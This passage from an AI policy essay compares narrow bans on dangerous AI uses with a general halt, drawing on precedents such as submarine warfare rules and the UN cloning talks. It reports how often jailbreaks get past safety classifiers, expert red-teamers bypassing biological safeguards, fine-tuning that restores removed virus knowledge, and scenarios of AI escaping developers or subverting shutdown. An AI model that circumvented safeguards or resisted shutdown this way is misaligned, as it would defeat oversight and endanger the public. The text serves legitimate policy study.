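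An attempt at a wider ban did worse. In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a treaty against reproductive cloning, a practice hardly any government defended. The United States and its allies insisted that the treaty ban research cloning too. The negotiations deadlocked, and in 2005 the General Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration, adopted by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Governments could probably have agreed to ban reproductive cloning if none of them had insisted on including research cloning.

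### Submarines that had to give warning

In 1930 and again in 1936, naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship without first getting the people on board to safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. By 1939, dozens of countries, including Germany, had accepted the rule.

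On the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than 100 people. The submarine's captain apparently mistook the liner for a warship. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which made it more dangerous for submarines to give a warning. Germany loosened its orders in stages, and by August 1940 it was sinking ships around Britain on sight. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor. At Nuremberg, the judges declined to base Admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the submarine rules, partly because the US Navy had fought the same way.

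The rule that submarines must warn merchant ships and get their crews to safety before sinking them was about as clear as the ban on blinding lasers, and violations such as sinking a liner were hard to hide. It failed because it took away most of what made submarines useful. A submarine depends on surprise, and on the surface a single gun on a merchant ship could sink it. It also had no room for another ship's crew. American submarines sank more than half the merchant tonnage that Japan lost in the Second World War, and they could hardly have done that while giving warnings.

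### Narrow bans on AI so far

The EU's AI Act has banned eight practices since February 2025. They include scoring people on their social behavior, inferring employees' emotions at work, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. A company that breaks the rules can be fined €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The European Commission announced that a ninth ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

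None of these bans limits how capable a model may be, and the AI Act exempts military uses. The nudification ban is too new to judge. It should get the apps out of app stores, and victims can often prove a violation by showing the picture. But anyone can download an image model and run it at home, so the ban, like the American controls on encryption, probably won't stop determined users.

AI companies also restrict help with biological weapons. They usually do this with a classifier, a second model that reads the conversation and blocks dangerous answers. In a January 2025 test by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 attempts to trick a model from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Still, at that rate, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A company can reduce this risk by closing the accounts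 of people who keep trying, if it notices them.

The newest restriction concerns cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are keeping their methods secret. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but they announced no halt to the research.

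The companies had been more open earlier in the year. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The companies seem unwilling to publish weaknesses in cryptography that people already rely on.

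The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people trust cryptography because others have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though the argument doesn't depend on that. It also helps that defenders can switch to newer standards, which rely on different mathematics and are built to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027 instead of several years from now. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), similarly said in July that this is a good time to find the flaws because the world is already replacing its old cryptography.

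This reasoning is much weaker where defenders can't fix the weaknesses that researchers expose. A company can replace an encryption algorithm with a software update, but a recipe for a more contagious virus stays dangerous until somebody develops a vaccine and gives it to billions of people.

### Limits on recursive self-improvement

Using AI to build better AI is also a particular use, so governments could restrict it without stopping AI development in general. Amodei proposed a speed limit on it as one of the principles in his November essay. A company that had trained a significantly more capable frontier model would wait 60–90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's own version, a 14-day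 wait, exempts safety and security work.

Amodei wants to rule out "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He doesn't want to ban all AI assistance, because companies have used models for years on mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. This limit on autonomy would give people time to examine each model before it helps to build the next.

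Two estimates suggest that the waiting periods would add much less time than the year or two Amodei hoped for in September. The estimates, from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) and from Lifland, both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they aren't independent.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
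|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | No separate estimate | No separate estimate | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | No estimate |

The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. At Gould and Bostock's rate of 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting, a one-year delay would require waiting nearly six months. Häggström, a critic of Anthropic who thinks companies should stop altogether, gets a similarly small figure of 84 days by multiplying a 14-day wait by six more generations of models.

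Enforcing the rule would require answers to several awkward questions:

- Is the new model significantly more capable? A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the rule covers every small improvement.
- Is the work capability research? An engineer who makes training more efficient may be helping safety researchers and capability researchers equally.
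- How much of the research is AI doing? Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more research progress.

An embedded evaluator with access to usage records could answer the last question better than an outsider, though still roughly. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that nobody has properly defined how pacing would work, and that policymakers may later adopt a flawed version if nobody develops a good one now.

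Representative Greg Casar wants to ban recursive self-improvement altogether. *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* (Birenbaum, 2026) reports that he will again lead the Congressional Progressive Caucus and will meet weekly with the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries. His idea will therefore probably be considered, although the caucus, with more than 100 members, is far from a majority of the House. A ban would have to specify how much human involvement it requires. If the law required only that a person approve each training run, a company could comply by having somebody sign off on plans that AI had written, much as a president could approve a nuclear strike from a list of options that AI had prepared.

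Among past bans, the submarine rule is the closest match to a limit on AI research that runs at machine speed. Such research is valuable because people don't slow it down, just as submarines were valuable because they could attack without warning. A company or country that obeyed the limit could fall behind one that didn't, and a violation inside a data center would be much harder to see than a sunken ship.

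### Whether anyone can remove a dangerous capability

General models tend to gain useful and dangerous abilities together. A model that can find security flaws to fix them can also find them to exploit, and the mathematical skill that proves theorems presumably also helps to break codes. If a government bans the dangerous use, the ability is still in the weights, available to anyone who gets past the safeguards or steals a copy. The model itself could also use it if it pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Even *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, relies on separating dangerous abilities from useful ones, since it would have a new agency supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

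One reply is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed material relevant to biological weapons. The models did little better than chance on questions about such weapons and about as well as ordinary models on everything else. They still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could use the information when it was in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search engine is less safe than one without. The models were also far smaller than frontier models, and a more capable model might infer some of what its developer had left out.

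Filtering training data is promising for biology because much of the danger lies in specialized facts. It is much less promising for hacking, which depends on general programming skill, and for deception, which a model could learn from ordinary novels. Removing everything relevant to either skill would leave a developer with a model of little commercial value.

Companies can instead restrict who uses a capability. OpenAI at first limited Astra's strongest hacking features to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic has gone further and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Parekh adds that the pause is to last until the company's misuse classifiers improve.

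These restrictions are getting harder to break. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts needed 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. The experts still succeeded against every system they tested. Access controls also stop working once anyone publishes the weights of a comparable model, and they don't apply to the developer's own staff and agents, who use the strongest models first. The controls therefore offer little protection against an AI that escapes from its developer's computers.

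Developers could also build specialized models in place of general ones, as Aguirre proposes. Specialized models work well for some tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but general models have caught up on others. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems built for mathematics scored 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a silver-medal result. A year later, general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold. If that pattern continued, people who gave up general models would lose more each year.

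Specialized models can be dangerous too. The developers of Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Black and colleagues (2025) then gave the model extra training on 110 viruses that infect people and recovered some of the missing ability. Evo 2's weights were public, so nobody could have stopped a group with harmful aims from doing the same.

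### How the two approaches compare

| | Narrow restraint | General halt |
|---|---|---|
| Precedents | Many, mostly for things of modest value | None for a technology used across the economy |
| Cost to those restrained | Often low, but high for limits on AI research | Very high |
| Visibility of violations | Good when victims can show the harm, poor inside a company | Fairly good for large training runs, but declining as algorithms improve |
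| Harm prevented | Misuses that somebody has thought to ban | Most risks from models more capable than today's |
| Durability | Decades where demand was weak | Unknown, and compute limits would need regular tightening |

Narrow restraint has far more precedent than a general halt. The cases that Maas collected for Verfassungsblog are mostly single devices or projects, such as nuclear-powered aircraft and the radioactive "death dust" that three countries considered as a weapon. The closest precedents for giving up a whole technology come from single countries. Japan banned firearms while it was largely closed to foreigners, and Italy closed its nuclear plants but kept buying electricity from France, much of it nuclear. A country that halted AI on its own could likewise keep using foreign models, but the halt would not protect it from the risks of those models.

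Bans on particular capabilities have many precedents partly because those bans were easy. Governments gave up blinding lasers because they hardly needed them, so a long list of such bans is weak evidence of whether they would give up something they wanted as much as they wanted submarines.

How much harm each approach would prevent depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that narrow bans have an 80 percent chance of taking effect and would halve the risk from misuse but not reduce the risk from loss of control, while a general halt has a 20 percent chance of taking effect but would remove 80 percent of the total risk.

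| Source of the 10 percent risk | Expected reduction from narrow bans | Expected reduction from pursuing a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points misuse, 2 points loss of control | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 2 points misuse, 8 points loss of control | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |

Two people who agree about the politics can still disagree about whether to pursue narrow bans or a general halt, because one mainly fears terrorists with AI and the other mainly fears the AI itself. Governments could also try both, though the failed cloning treaty suggests that campaigning for one might hurt the other. A broad proposal can lose the support of people who favor some restrictions. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) favors an AI agency and might accept a temporary pause of several years, but he opposes the bill because it would permanently ban research in one country.

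The best case for narrow restraint is that governments can start now, using laws they know how to write against harms that are already visible. Patients and businesses keep the benefits of AI, so fewer of them have reason to fight the rules. A mistake is also easier to correct when it affects one use instead of an entire industry. Narrow rules also don't need a central body to approve each step of AI progress, which matters to Carlsmith because he worries that many international schemes for restraint would concentrate power.

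The best case for a general halt is that the gravest risk may not come from any use that a government could name and ban. A ban on a use works by deterring people or punishing them afterwards. If a developer loses control of a highly capable system, the developer may have broken no rule, the threat of a fine won't deter the system, and people may not survive to pass a better law. Narrow bans also require somebody to identify dangerous abilities in advance, and even Pachocki can't predict which will emerge next. A halt would cover unforeseen abilities too, and inspectors could enforce it without deciding what each training run was for.

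Among narrow measures, limits on recursive self-improvement come closest to addressing the risk of a system that nobody could control, but they have the weakest historical support. The bans with the best precedents, such as those on fake nudes and blinding lasers, would not stop a company from building such a system.
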